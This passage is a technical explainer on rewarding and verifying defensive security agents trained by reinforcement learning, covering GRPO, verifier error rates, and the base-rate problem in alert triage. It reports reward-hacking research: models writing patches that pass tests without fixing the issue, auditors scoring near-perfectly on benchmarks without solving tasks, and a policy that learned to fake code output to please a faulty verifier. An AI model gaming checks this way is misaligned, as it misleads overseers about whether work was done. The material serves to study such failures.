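# Verifying rewards for defensive security agents when attacks are rare

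## What defensive security agents do and how reward trains them

A defensive security agent is a program, built around a large language model, that looks for signs of attack in an organisation's computer records and decides how to respond. It works in or alongside a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's machines, accounts and networks for intruders. Like a human analyst, it decides whether a warning deserves attention, checks the records for related evidence, and decides whether to cut off a machine or an account. Developers can train such an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the score each attempt receives. The method suits programming well because a computer can run a program and test it. It will suit defence as well only if someone can check reliably, and without much effort, that a defensive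 decision was right. Much of the difficulty arises because almost everything a SOC examines is harmless.

### One login, from log record to containment

Suppose an employee's account signs in to the company's email at 3:12 in the morning from an unfamiliar laptop, forty minutes after signing in from an office two thousand kilometres away. The identity system logs each sign-in as a single line with the account, time, device and network address. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the US standards institute's guide, calls any observable occurrence of this kind an "event" and gives login attempts as an example. The word implies no suspicion, and events are extremely common. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company of only 200 people and the services they use, and its logs recorded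 415,040 events a day.

A detection rule raises an alert on the 3:12 login because it came from an unknown device and because it suggests impossible travel, meaning two logins too far apart for one person to have made both. Canale lists both among the signs of a compromised laptop. An alert means only that some activity may be an attack. The employee may have bought a new laptop and connected through a privacy service with servers abroad. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, call such cases benign triggers. In these cases the rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern, but the activity is legitimate, and only local context can show that it is.

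The next step is triage, which means deciding whether to close the alert as harmless or escalate it to a human analyst for investigation. A closed alert may get no further review, so if the 3:12 visitor was a thief, the theft may continue. A needless escalation wastes an analyst's time. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the security company CrowdStrike, estimates this at about an hour per alert.

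An investigator then searches other logs to find out whether the visitor passed the second login check, which files the session opened, and whether the same network address tried other accounts. The trail can be long. In Canale's description of an intrusion at a large provider, a stolen session leads to a credential for the production systems, then to a session there, and finally to a container (a packaged running program) that reads data it should not. Each step leaves a trace in a different system's log, and no single trace is conclusive.

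If the suspicion holds up, the defenders contain the threat by ending the session, resetting the account or isolating the laptop. They may have little time. Microsoft warned in November 2025 that ransomware can encrypt an organisation's whole environment in under an hour.

AI agents now take on work at every step after the alert. In April 2026 Microsoft extended Defender's triage agent from phishing emails to alerts about identities and cloud systems. The agent starts when a supported alert appears, gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. According to Microsoft's documentation, it automatically resolves alerts it classifies as false and leaves those it classifies as real open for an analyst. The identity alerts, which the documentation lists as in preview, include password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. For the investigation step, *Towards Agentic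 Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes several coordinated language models that query logs and put an alert in context.

Containment carries more risk, because a mistake locks out an innocent employee, but vendors have automated it too. In July 2026, Blackpoint Cyber put on general sale an agent designed to contain high-confidence identity threats in Microsoft 365 and Google accounts without a human, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). Such an agent could respond to a thief at 3:12 before any analyst had read the alert.

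*Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reported in November on a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI. The survey found that 39% of respondents were using AI in full production in their SOCs and that 55% of alerts are never investigated. Dropzone has a commercial interest in both figures, but if the second is even roughly right, the realistic alternative to having an agent judge an alert is often that nobody looks at it.

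### Policy, reward and verifier

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, here an alert and its context, the policy writes a response word by word, sampling each word from the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations. The response then receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the model to make responses like the highly rewarded ones more probable, and the cycle repeats over thousands of steps.

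*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) contrasts two sources of reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model trained on people's preferences supplies the reward, whereas reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a deterministic checker. The checker may be a set of unit tests, a comparison with a known answer or a program that checks proofs. The verifier is whatever decides that a response earns reward, whether a program, a person or another model. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, point out that training amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes.

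Much of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and GRPO scores each answer against the others. Take the 3:12 login, suppose that it really was a theft, and let the policy write four responses. Three escalate the alert and one closes it. The verifier pays 1 for each escalation and 0 for the closure, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. GRPO turns each reward r into a relative score:

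relative score = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each escalation therefore scores (1 − 0.75) / 0.43, or about +0.58, and the closure scores (0 − 0.75) / 0.43, or about −1.73. Training makes the three escalating responses more likely and the closing one less likely. In the basic version of the method, every word of a response gets the same score, so a correct verdict gets as much credit after muddled reasoning as after sound reasoning.

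A response's score depends on the other responses in its group. If only one of the four had escalated, that response would have scored +1.73, three times as much for the same words and the same reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the score as depending entirely on a response's value relative to other responses to the same prompt.

When all four rewards are equal, every difference from the mean is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes. In a SOC, a policy that closes every alert gets four rewards of 1 on each harmless alert and four rewards of 0 on each attack. As long as none of its samples escalates anything, the rewards do nothing to change this behavior.

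Khanna and colleagues used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter model on real alerts. Their training set held 388,336 alerts gathered from Windows computers over eight weeks, each labeled malicious or benign by a human. The model read an alert, wrote out its reasoning and ended with "malicious" or "benign". It earned a reward of 1 if the response had the required format and the answer matched the label, and 0 otherwise. Earlier training on the model's own successful reasoning had brought accuracy on later, unseen alerts to 76.0%. Adding GRPO raised it to 82.6%.

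The verifier in this experiment compares two words, so little can go wrong in the comparison itself. It has no access to the computer that produced the alert and cannot check whether an intruder was there. It relies entirely on the labels, which serve as the answer key, the record of what was truly an attack that is used to score each decision. The 82.6% is therefore a rate of agreement with human analysts.

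### The four outcomes of a detection decision

A detector checks an item, such as a login, and either raises an alert or does not. The item may or may not be part of an attack, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Item is an attack | Item is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Detector raises an alert | Caught attack (true positive, TP) | False alarm (false positive, FP) |
| Detector stays silent | Missed attack (false negative, FN) | Correct silence (true negative, TN) |

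Four measures come straight from the counts in these cells:

- Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector catches, TP / (TP + FN). Another name for it is the true-positive rate.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that set off an alert, FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, TP / (TP + FP).
- The base rate is the share of all examined items that really are attacks, (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN). It describes the traffic, before any detector has touched it.

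Recall and the false-alarm rate are each calculated from a single column of the table, so neither depends on the mix of attacks and harmless items. Precision uses both columns, so a detector with the same recall and false-alarm rate has lower precision where attacks are rarer.

The table also applies to triage, with "escalates" in place of "raises an alert" and "closes" in place of "stays silent". Tsegai and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario, 225 related to the attack and 1,022 harmless. They gave each agent one alert and a set of tools for searching the surrounding logs. The best of five common agent designs, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, escalated 134 of the 225 attack alerts, a recall of 0.596. Its published scores imply that it escalated only one harmless alert, for a precision above 99%. An analyst who saw only the escalated alerts would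 have rated the agent highly, because they would not have seen the 91 attack alerts it closed.

The team's own design, in which separate agents propose, challenge and judge each verdict, missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with about 11% for the simpler agent. A low analyst workload doesn't by itself show that an agent is good, because an agent that closed every alert would send analysts nothing and miss every attack.

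Attacks make up 18% of the alerts in this benchmark, but they would be a far smaller share of the raw events, because detection rules had already filtered the logs. The 18% is therefore not a base rate in the sense above.

"False positive" means different errors for detectors and verifiers. For a detector, it is an alert on harmless activity, and Microsoft's triage agent marks the alerts it resolves "False Positive" in this sense. For a verifier, as Gupta and Joshi define it, it is a reward for an incorrect response. Suppose an analyst mislabelled the 3:12 theft as benign and a triage model closes the alert. The verdict matches the label, so the verifier gives a reward of 1. Closing the alert is a false negative in detection terms, while the reward is a false positive by the verifier's definition.

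From here on, "false alarm" means only a detector's alert on harmless activity, and "missed attack" means an attack that goes undetected. A "wrongly rewarded response" is a bad response that the verifier accepts, and a "wrongly rejected response" is a good response that it rejects.

### Checking a report that nothing happened

When a coding agent repairs a function, the verifier runs the function and compares its output with the expected output. Some bad programs pass, but a passing test is still evidence that the repair works, and anyone can rerun the test. A security agent usually closes an alert or raises none. If it reports that a 3:12 login was harmless, the verifier has no comparable test to run.

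The searches behind the report are one candidate, but they are weak evidence. An agent that finds no related activity has learned only that its particular search returned nothing. In the experiments of Tsegai and colleagues, when investigations retrieved no records, the agents correctly closed 937 harmless alerts but also closed 211 attack alerts. One of the five designs, which lets each search result guide the next search, closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. The researchers could count these errors because they had an answer key that the agents could not see. A SOC has no such key in normal operation, so it may be unable to tell a correct closure from a missed attack for weeks.

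*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) makes the general argument that a break-in can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a system that has not failed yet may still fail later. Herley mentions using a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which does not prove that the password is safe.

Herley's argument applies only partly to the agent's report. Herley's claims are about an open-ended future, while the report is about a login that has already happened and either was or was not a theft, so later evidence could refute it. But Herley also assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs, and a patient intruder tries to keep them from noticing. Someone would have to re-examine the login to refute the report, and usually nobody does once the alert is closed.

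## How a passing test works as a reward, and where it fails

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can confirm a finished grid in a minute or two. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Wei names five properties that make a task checkable:

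1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a computer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

Wei calls this relationship a law but supports it with a general observation: virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and AI has solved most benchmarks that are easy to check. The list of properties is more useful as a checklist, and coding does well on it.

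*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a pipeline that turns ordinary software development into training tasks. The pipeline starts from a change that developers merged into a GitHub project to fix a reported issue. It separates the fix from its tests and returns the project to its broken state. It then builds a script that must fail on the broken project and pass once the developers' fix is applied. The policy receives the issue and the broken project, writes its own fix, and earns a reward if the script passes.

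Such a script meets the first property because the project's maintainers have already accepted one solution, and the script applies the same criterion to every attempt. Most test suites finish in seconds or minutes, and a laboratory can run thousands of copies at once. A single run only passes or fails, so the reward isn't continuous, but Wei points out that averaging over many problems produces a graded score. GRPO can also work with pass-or-fail results, provided a group contains both passes and failures. The script's main weakness is noise, because it checks only the behavior that somebody thought to test.

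Someone has to write the tests first, but that work makes every later check easy. Wei notes that without tests, following another person's code to see whether it works can take as long as writing it. The human labels that Khanna and colleagues used for triage also had to be made in advance, but a test, unlike a label, produces new evidence about each program it runs.

### How often tests reward a wrong fix

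In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured the noise by attacking the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source Python projects. For each task, a model saw the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the developers' fix (the reference fix), then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Whenever a patch passed, a script ran it and the reference fix on the same inputs and compared the results.

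With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the tests for 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. One accepted patch applied the right settings only to the file names that appeared in the test. The tests were the same in both experiments, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests, and a stronger policy may find holes that a weaker one missed.

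The 57.8% probably overstates what a policy would find in training. The stronger attacker had part of the reference fix, which a policy would not have, and the rate fell to 32.0% when Rajan hid it. A patch can also differ from the reference and still be a reasonable solution. With the fix hidden, the rate was 10.2% when only differences on inputs described in the issue were counted. The sample covers only two Python projects, so these figures may not hold elsewhere.

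A policy in training is usually trying to solve the problem rather than cheat as an attacker would, so Rajan examined data that developers had already used to train a coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B. They had kept each recorded attempt because its patch passed the tests, so the tests had in effect acted as the reward. Rajan ran 873 patches whose text differed from the reference fix. On a case described in the issue, 19.4% of them gave a different result from the reference, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. A second model's review put the possible range between 6.4% and 10.5%. No person labeled these cases, which is a weakness, but each rests on a difference that appeared when the code ran. One of the wrong fixes left a login component without its signature checks.

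Tests can also reject correct solutions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that did this. Writing extra tests can make the problem worse. When a model wrote new tests to block the wrong patches, the reference fix failed 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result, so using those tests would have penalized a correct answer. Another model judged whether the new tests worked. Rajan could check 61 of its approvals by running the code, and 30 were wrong. The model reported that seven of eight weak tasks had been repaired, but running the code confirmed only one.

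Rajan could find all these errors because programs can be rerun. Anyone can run the new patch and the reference fix on the same input and compare the results. Someone must still decide whether a difference matters, and the reviewing model classified 91 of the 169 differences in the training data as harmless. But the comparison itself doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and it leads directly to a repair, which is a test that the reference passes and the wrong fix fails. Such a test now exists for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes that Rajan eventually confirmed in that data. The model calls for the SWE-bench checks cost $14.36. A SOC cannot recheck an old label this way because it cannot rerun the intrusion.

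A policy can also pass tests without working on the problem. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated auditor that obtained near-perfect scores on nine of ten agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. In the Qwen Team's training runs, 4.32% of attempts retrieved a published solution. Those attempts passed 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all attempts, so the reward favored retrieving solutions.

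In response, the team filtered out tasks whose tests did not match their instructions and monitored the steps that led to each patch. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. *The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as the policy improves, so even in coding, a good verifier needs continual maintenance.

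### What a verifier's errors do to training

Suppose a verifier wrongly rewards a share a of bad responses and wrongly rejects a share b of good ones. A bad response then earns a on average, and a good one earns 1 − b. Gupta and Joshi put both cases into one formula:

expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × q

Here q is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from every reward, which cancels the constant a and leaves the useful signal scaled by 1 − a − b. This factor, called Youden's J, is the share of good responses that the verifier rewards (the true-positive rate) minus the share of bad responses that it rewards (the false-positive rate). J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one no better than chance.

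For example, suppose half of a policy's responses are good, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, so J = 0.7. A perfect verifier would give good responses a relative score of +1 and bad ones −1, a gap of 2. With the imperfect verifier, the average gap is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, 0.7 / 0.497, or about 1.41, so the policy still moves in the right direction, but more slowly.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens over a whole training run. In their simplified model, p is the probability that the policy gives a bad response to a particular prompt, and it changes at the rate

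dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. While p lies between 0 and 1, every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- When J is above zero, bad responses die out. Errors cost time, and at J = 0.5 training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier.
- When J is zero, the rewards contain no information about quality and the policy drifts.
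- When J is below zero, the verifier rewards bad responses more often than good ones, and bad responses take over.

The researchers trained a small Qwen model to write Python while deliberately corrupting its rewards. Accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when J was below zero.

The model predicts that errors don't change the final result if J is above zero, but it assumes unlimited training. Gupta and Joshi report that in the same experiments, the final score was 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong rewards, so wrong rewards did somewhat more damage. The effect of errors also varies between models. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered one Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by less than four points. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were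 flipped, even though J was still 0.4.

The equation describes one prompt at a time, and in triage the answer to each prompt is one of two words. If the 3:12 theft carries the wrong label, the verifier therefore rewards every closure and rejects every escalation, so J for that alert is −1. Correct labels on similar thefts can outweigh an isolated mistake. But if analysts mislabel the same kind of theft every time, nothing in the reward counteracts the error, and the policy learns to close that kind of alert.

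Rad and colleagues assume that errors occur at random among responses of the same quality. But real verifiers often make the same mistake whenever a response has a certain feature, and a policy can learn to produce that feature. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models on sums of long decimal numbers, a task that a program can score perfectly, and added one type of error at a time to the scoring.

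Random verifier errors mostly delayed learning. So did a rule that rejected correct answers written in a particular format, because the models stopped using that format. Consistently rewarding certain kinds of wrong answers did more harm. A verifier that accepted any answer close to the right one was rewarding nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost all responses in a group then earned the same reward, and learning stalled. When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy also stayed below the level reached with a clean verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy collapsed to 0.6% when the accepted word was "python", compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. The model had learned to write something that looked like Python code and to invent the code's output.

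The two words had such different effects because of the habits that came with them. A model can open with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic, but pretending to run code replaced the arithmetic. The verifier's error rate before training did little to predict collapse, which could happen even when that rate was very low. This complicates Wei's fourth property, because a check that tracks quality closely on a model's current responses can stop tracking it once training changes those responses.

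Gupta and Joshi also conclude, across 58 studies, that errors a policy can learn to trigger do more harm than random ones. In one study, a language model acting as judge tended to approve responses with a certain kind of opening, and 94.26% of the policy's outputs became just the phrase "Thought Process:". A loophole doesn't always do this much harm. In another study, weak coding tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points while accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed, because the policy received undeserved rewards without learning to seek them. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, so it is uncertain how far the evidence applies to security agents.

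### Defensive tasks that come close to the standard

Some security work fits the coding pattern because it ends in a program that someone can run. The clearest case is repairing a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. A vulnerability report often includes an input that crashes the program. To check a patch, the verifier rebuilds the program and replays that input under a sanitizer, a tool that detects illegal memory use, to see whether the fault recurs. Functional tests can then show whether the program still works normally.

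*Reinforcement Building* (Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of check to train repair agents. GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward raised the 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4 model from 45.5% to 57.5% on a repair benchmark after 384 training attempts, and to 77.7% after 1,408. A much smaller Gemma model, which started at 4.8%, made no significant gain even after 3,584. The smaller model's result fits the equation of Rad and colleagues, in which p² × (1 − p)² is close to zero when nearly every response is bad, so a policy that almost never succeeds can't learn much even from a sound verifier.

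The main method in Lbath and colleagues improves the tools and instructions around the model without changing the model itself, and uses the same kind of check. Here, to guard against patches that merely hide the crash, the researchers required each patch to prevent crashes on variants of the crashing input, pass a check for memory leaks and still process the project's ordinary sample inputs without error.

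*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 patching agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. The three best agents passed more than 97% of tasks when the only check was a replay of the original crash. Their pass rates fell to between 75% and 82% when the check used many variants of the crashing input. When the patched program also had to pass the project's tests and match a reference fix on harmless inputs, only 57% to 59% of the patches passed. Averaged over all the agents, replay alone inflated the success rate 1.83-fold.

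Replay can miss a flaw that a patch leaves in place, as happened with mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. The compiler packed a function's arguments incorrectly, and the program crashed later, when another component tried to read them. The developers corrected the compiler. The agent instead added a guard where the program crashed, which stopped the reported failure but left the compiler producing bad instructions. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) makes the general point that a patch can pass every replay-based check even though an attacker can still reach the flaw by another route.

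*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness with two agents. One patches a program, the other attacks the patched version, and every attack that works becomes a new test for the next patch. In 41% of runs, the attacker found a different working exploit after the patch had blocked the first. Human developers also leave such gaps. In 2016, the Java library plexus-utils fixed a bug that let archives write files outside their target folder. The fix compared folder names letter by letter, so archives could still write to a neighboring folder whose name began with the target's name, and the project didn't close that gap until 2025. A search that finds no exploit doesn't prove the patch is sound, for the reason Herley gives, but any exploit it does find remains useful as a test.

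A check that accepts any crash can be too lenient. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes training an agent to produce an input that triggers one known flaw. Large C and C++ programs can crash in dozens of other ways, so a crash alone is weak evidence that the input triggered that flaw. The developers considered using a language model as judge, but its verdicts on the same input varied between runs. They instead required both the type of fault and its location to match the sanitizer's report of the known flaw.

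Many security patches lack the materials for such checks. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026) examined 634 cases in which a security fix had to be carried over to another version of the software. Only 45 had a program that would build, a usable developer test, a working demonstration of the flaw and a reference patch that passed. When execution isn't possible, developers fall back on weaker rewards that don't show whether a flaw has been fixed. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes repair systems rewarded for patches whose text resembles the reference, and flaw detectors rewarded for matching labels.

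Threat-intelligence questions come close to the standard in a different way, because they have an answer key. Analysts in this field translate reports about flaws and attackers into standard codes that tools can use. In *Minerva*, Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026) collected 32,000 training examples of 16 such tasks. One task is to identify a flaw's category in a public catalog from its description. Others are to identify which known attack technique a detection rule is meant to catch, or which countermeasures suit a described behavior.

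A program scores each answer against the published one. Single codes must match exactly, lists earn credit for overlap, and an attack technique in the right family can earn partial credit. Severity ratings earn more the closer they are to the official score, so the reward is closer to continuous than in most coding tasks. Because there were so many possible codes, the policy still had many questions on which no attempt was fully right. For most of these, the researchers gave a copy of the model the answer, asked it for a short justification, and trained the policy on the justifications that passed their filters. Across four models and 12 benchmarks, models trained this way scored 15.8 points above the untrained models and 4.3 points above those trained with GRPO alone.

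These questions have an answer key because experts have already classified the flaw or technique and published the result. No catalog covers the 3:12 login, so an agent could learn every published code and still close the wrong alert. A triage agent must also work out whether there is anything to fix, while a patching agent starts from a confirmed flaw.

Live detection and containment compare with Wei's five properties as follows.

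| Property | Live detection | Live containment |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | An attack happened or it didn't, but analysts can disagree about ambiguous activity | Depends on whether there was an attack and on how much disruption was acceptable |
| Speed | About an hour of analyst time for an escalated alert; possibly weeks before a missed attack surfaces | The action takes seconds; finding out whether it was needed takes an investigation |
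| Scale | Programs can compare verdicts with stored labels in bulk, but new labels need people | Simulators can run many trials; a live network allows one action per incident |
| Low noise | A missed attack can look the same as a correct closure | Successful containment can hide what the suspect would have done next |
| Continuous reward | Available by averaging over many alerts with reliable labels | Possible if someone puts a price on damage and disruption |

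## Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

When attacks are rare, a detector can classify harmless activity correctly 99.9% of the time and still be wrong about nearly every alert it raises. The same problem affects any test for something rare. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), illustrates it with a medical test that correctly classifies 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the test flags about a hundred healthy people for every sick person it flags. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a positive result without considering how rare the disease is.

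### Axelsson's network

Axelsson imagined a small computer network with about two dozen users. It produces 1,000,000 audit records a day, which log what users and programs do. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. The figure of ten comes from an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave in system logs. Twenty of the million records therefore belong to attacks, a base rate of 2 in 100,000, or 0.002%.

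Bayes' theorem turns this base rate into a precision. The share of all items that are attacks and set off an alert is the base rate times the recall. The share that are harmless and set off an alert is (1 − base rate) times the false-alarm rate. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

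For a detector with perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, this gives

(0.00002 × 1) / (0.00002 × 1 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.67

Daily counts make the result easier to picture. Axelsson treats ten records as one event, so the network has 100,000 events a day, including two intrusions. The base rate stays the same.

| Recall | False-alarm rate | Intrusions caught per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
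|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 | 1 | 58% |
| 1.0 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| 0.7 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 | 100 | 1.4% |

The false-alarm rate affects the share of alerts that are real far more than recall does. Harmless events outnumber intrusions by about 50,000 to 1, so half of the alerts can be real only if the detector is 50,000 times more likely to raise an alert on an intrusion than on a harmless event. Raising recall from 0.7 to its maximum of 1 makes that ratio only 1.4 times larger, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 makes it 100 times larger.

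By contrast, an event that sets off no alert has at least a 99.998% chance of being harmless, even if the detector never catches an attack. We can therefore learn almost nothing about an agent's skill from how often its "harmless" verdicts on this network are correct.

Axelsson assumed that a security officer would tolerate precision no lower than 50%, and thought even that was optimistic. Nobody had tested this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

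Axelsson then compared published detectors with a target of 70% recall at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Several had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, and some of them also missed the recall target. On the imaginary network, their precision would have been between 0.15% and 15%. Detectors that flag unusual behavior did worst. The best detector in an evaluation for DARPA, the US defense research agency, came close to the target. It matched known attack patterns, and its recall fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks. The evaluation also used simulated traffic. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits a detector's performance, but added that nobody had shown the target to be unreachable.

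### What to count

In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) repeated the exercise for packets, the small units of data sent across a network. A site might receive 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour. If 0.37% of them set off false alarms, a typical rate for published detectors, analysts would get about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst read 12 alerts an hour, every shift would need about 36,900 analysts. For comparison, Erbacher cites a survey in which 37% of security executives at large companies reported more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about 14 an hour.

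Part of the gap comes from the choice of unit of analysis. Erbacher notes that false alarms are less of a problem when a detector judges whole sessions, each made up of many packets. Axelsson had already raised the "unit of analysis problem", the question of how much data a detector must examine before anyone can say it missed an intrusion.

A larger unit can raise the base rate without improving the alerts. Suppose the officer on Axelsson's network checks each day which of 24 users are under attack. If the two intrusions involve different users, the base rate is 2 in 24, or 8%, more than 4,000 times higher than before. But each user produces about 4,200 events a day, so a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 per event will raise at least one false alarm on about 98% of the harmless users. Because it flags nearly everyone every day, its precision is about 8%, no better than picking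 users at random. The larger unit helps only if the detector uses the extra records to distinguish the attacked users from the rest.

Results from real alerts also differ greatly depending on the unit counted. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers 14.4 million network alerts from the SOC of a US supercomputing center over about 19 months. Of these, 1,114, or one in 13,000, belonged to successful attacks. They came from only three attacks: 1,101 from a compromised database server, 12 from a second attack, and one from illicit cryptocurrency mining, on a day with 24,921 alerts. An agent that escalated only the database alerts would have a recall of 99% counted by alert but 33% counted by attack. If failed attempts also counted as attacks, 27% of the alerts would be real.

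Grouping alerts can also hide an attack. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a system that groups related alerts into an incident and gives the incident the majority label of its alerts, with ties counting as real. If one real alert is grouped with two harmless ones, the incident is labeled harmless.

Scoring rules can have an even larger effect. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, rescored 994 alerts from ThreaTrace, which looks for attacks in a graph of programs, files and network connections. ThreaTrace's own scoring counts attack nodes within two steps of an alert as detected and ignores false alarms within two steps of an attack node. Its precision was 93.8% by this method. When only the flagged nodes counted, precision was 0.7%, because seven of the 994 were on ThreaTrace's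 list of attack nodes. That list covered 3.6% of all nodes, so a random selection would have scored higher. Another project's list had only 46 attack nodes, compared with 12,852 on ThreaTrace's. The alerts' precision was 0.9% by that list, about 70 times better than chance.

### Filtering, corroboration and waiting

A triage agent usually reads alerts from detection rules rather than raw records, so the precision of those rules replaces the base rate in the formula. Suppose rules with perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 send an agent the 102 daily alerts from Axelsson's network. Two of them, about 2%, are real. If the agent escalates both, it can also escalate two of the 100 harmless alerts and still reach 50% precision. That allows a false-alarm rate of 2%, which is far easier to achieve than the 1 in 50,000 needed on raw records.

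Language models may already have a low enough false-alarm rate. In the benchmark study *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, misjudged none of 80 harmless alerts from two datasets, though it missed three of 55 real ones. But a perfect score on 80 harmless alerts is statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 4%. At the supercomputing center, which averaged about 25,000 alerts a day, that rate would mean nearly 1,000 needless escalations a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 harmless cases with no errors.

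Filtering also makes the remaining decisions harder. Harmless alerts reach the agent because they resemble attacks, so a false-alarm rate measured on ordinary traffic doesn't apply to them. And the agent can't catch attacks that the rules missed. Yang and colleagues found that four of eleven successful attacks at the center could not be detected from network alerts.

Requiring independent evidence is a stronger answer to Axelsson's argument. Suppose his network has two detectors, each with a recall of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, and raises an alert only when both flag the same event. If their errors are independent, the combined false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000,000 and the combined recall is 0.49. Precision rises from 1.4% to 91%, but the system misses about half the intrusions. Errors often share a cause, however. For example, an employee who connects a new laptop through a foreign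 privacy service sets off both the unknown-device rule and the impossible-travel rule. If the second detector repeats one in ten of the first one's false alarms, precision is only 9%.

Canale tested this kind of corroboration in the simulated company. Rules that matched single events against known attack patterns found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Another design kept a risk score r for each account or machine and updated it after every suspicious signal:

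new r = 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w)

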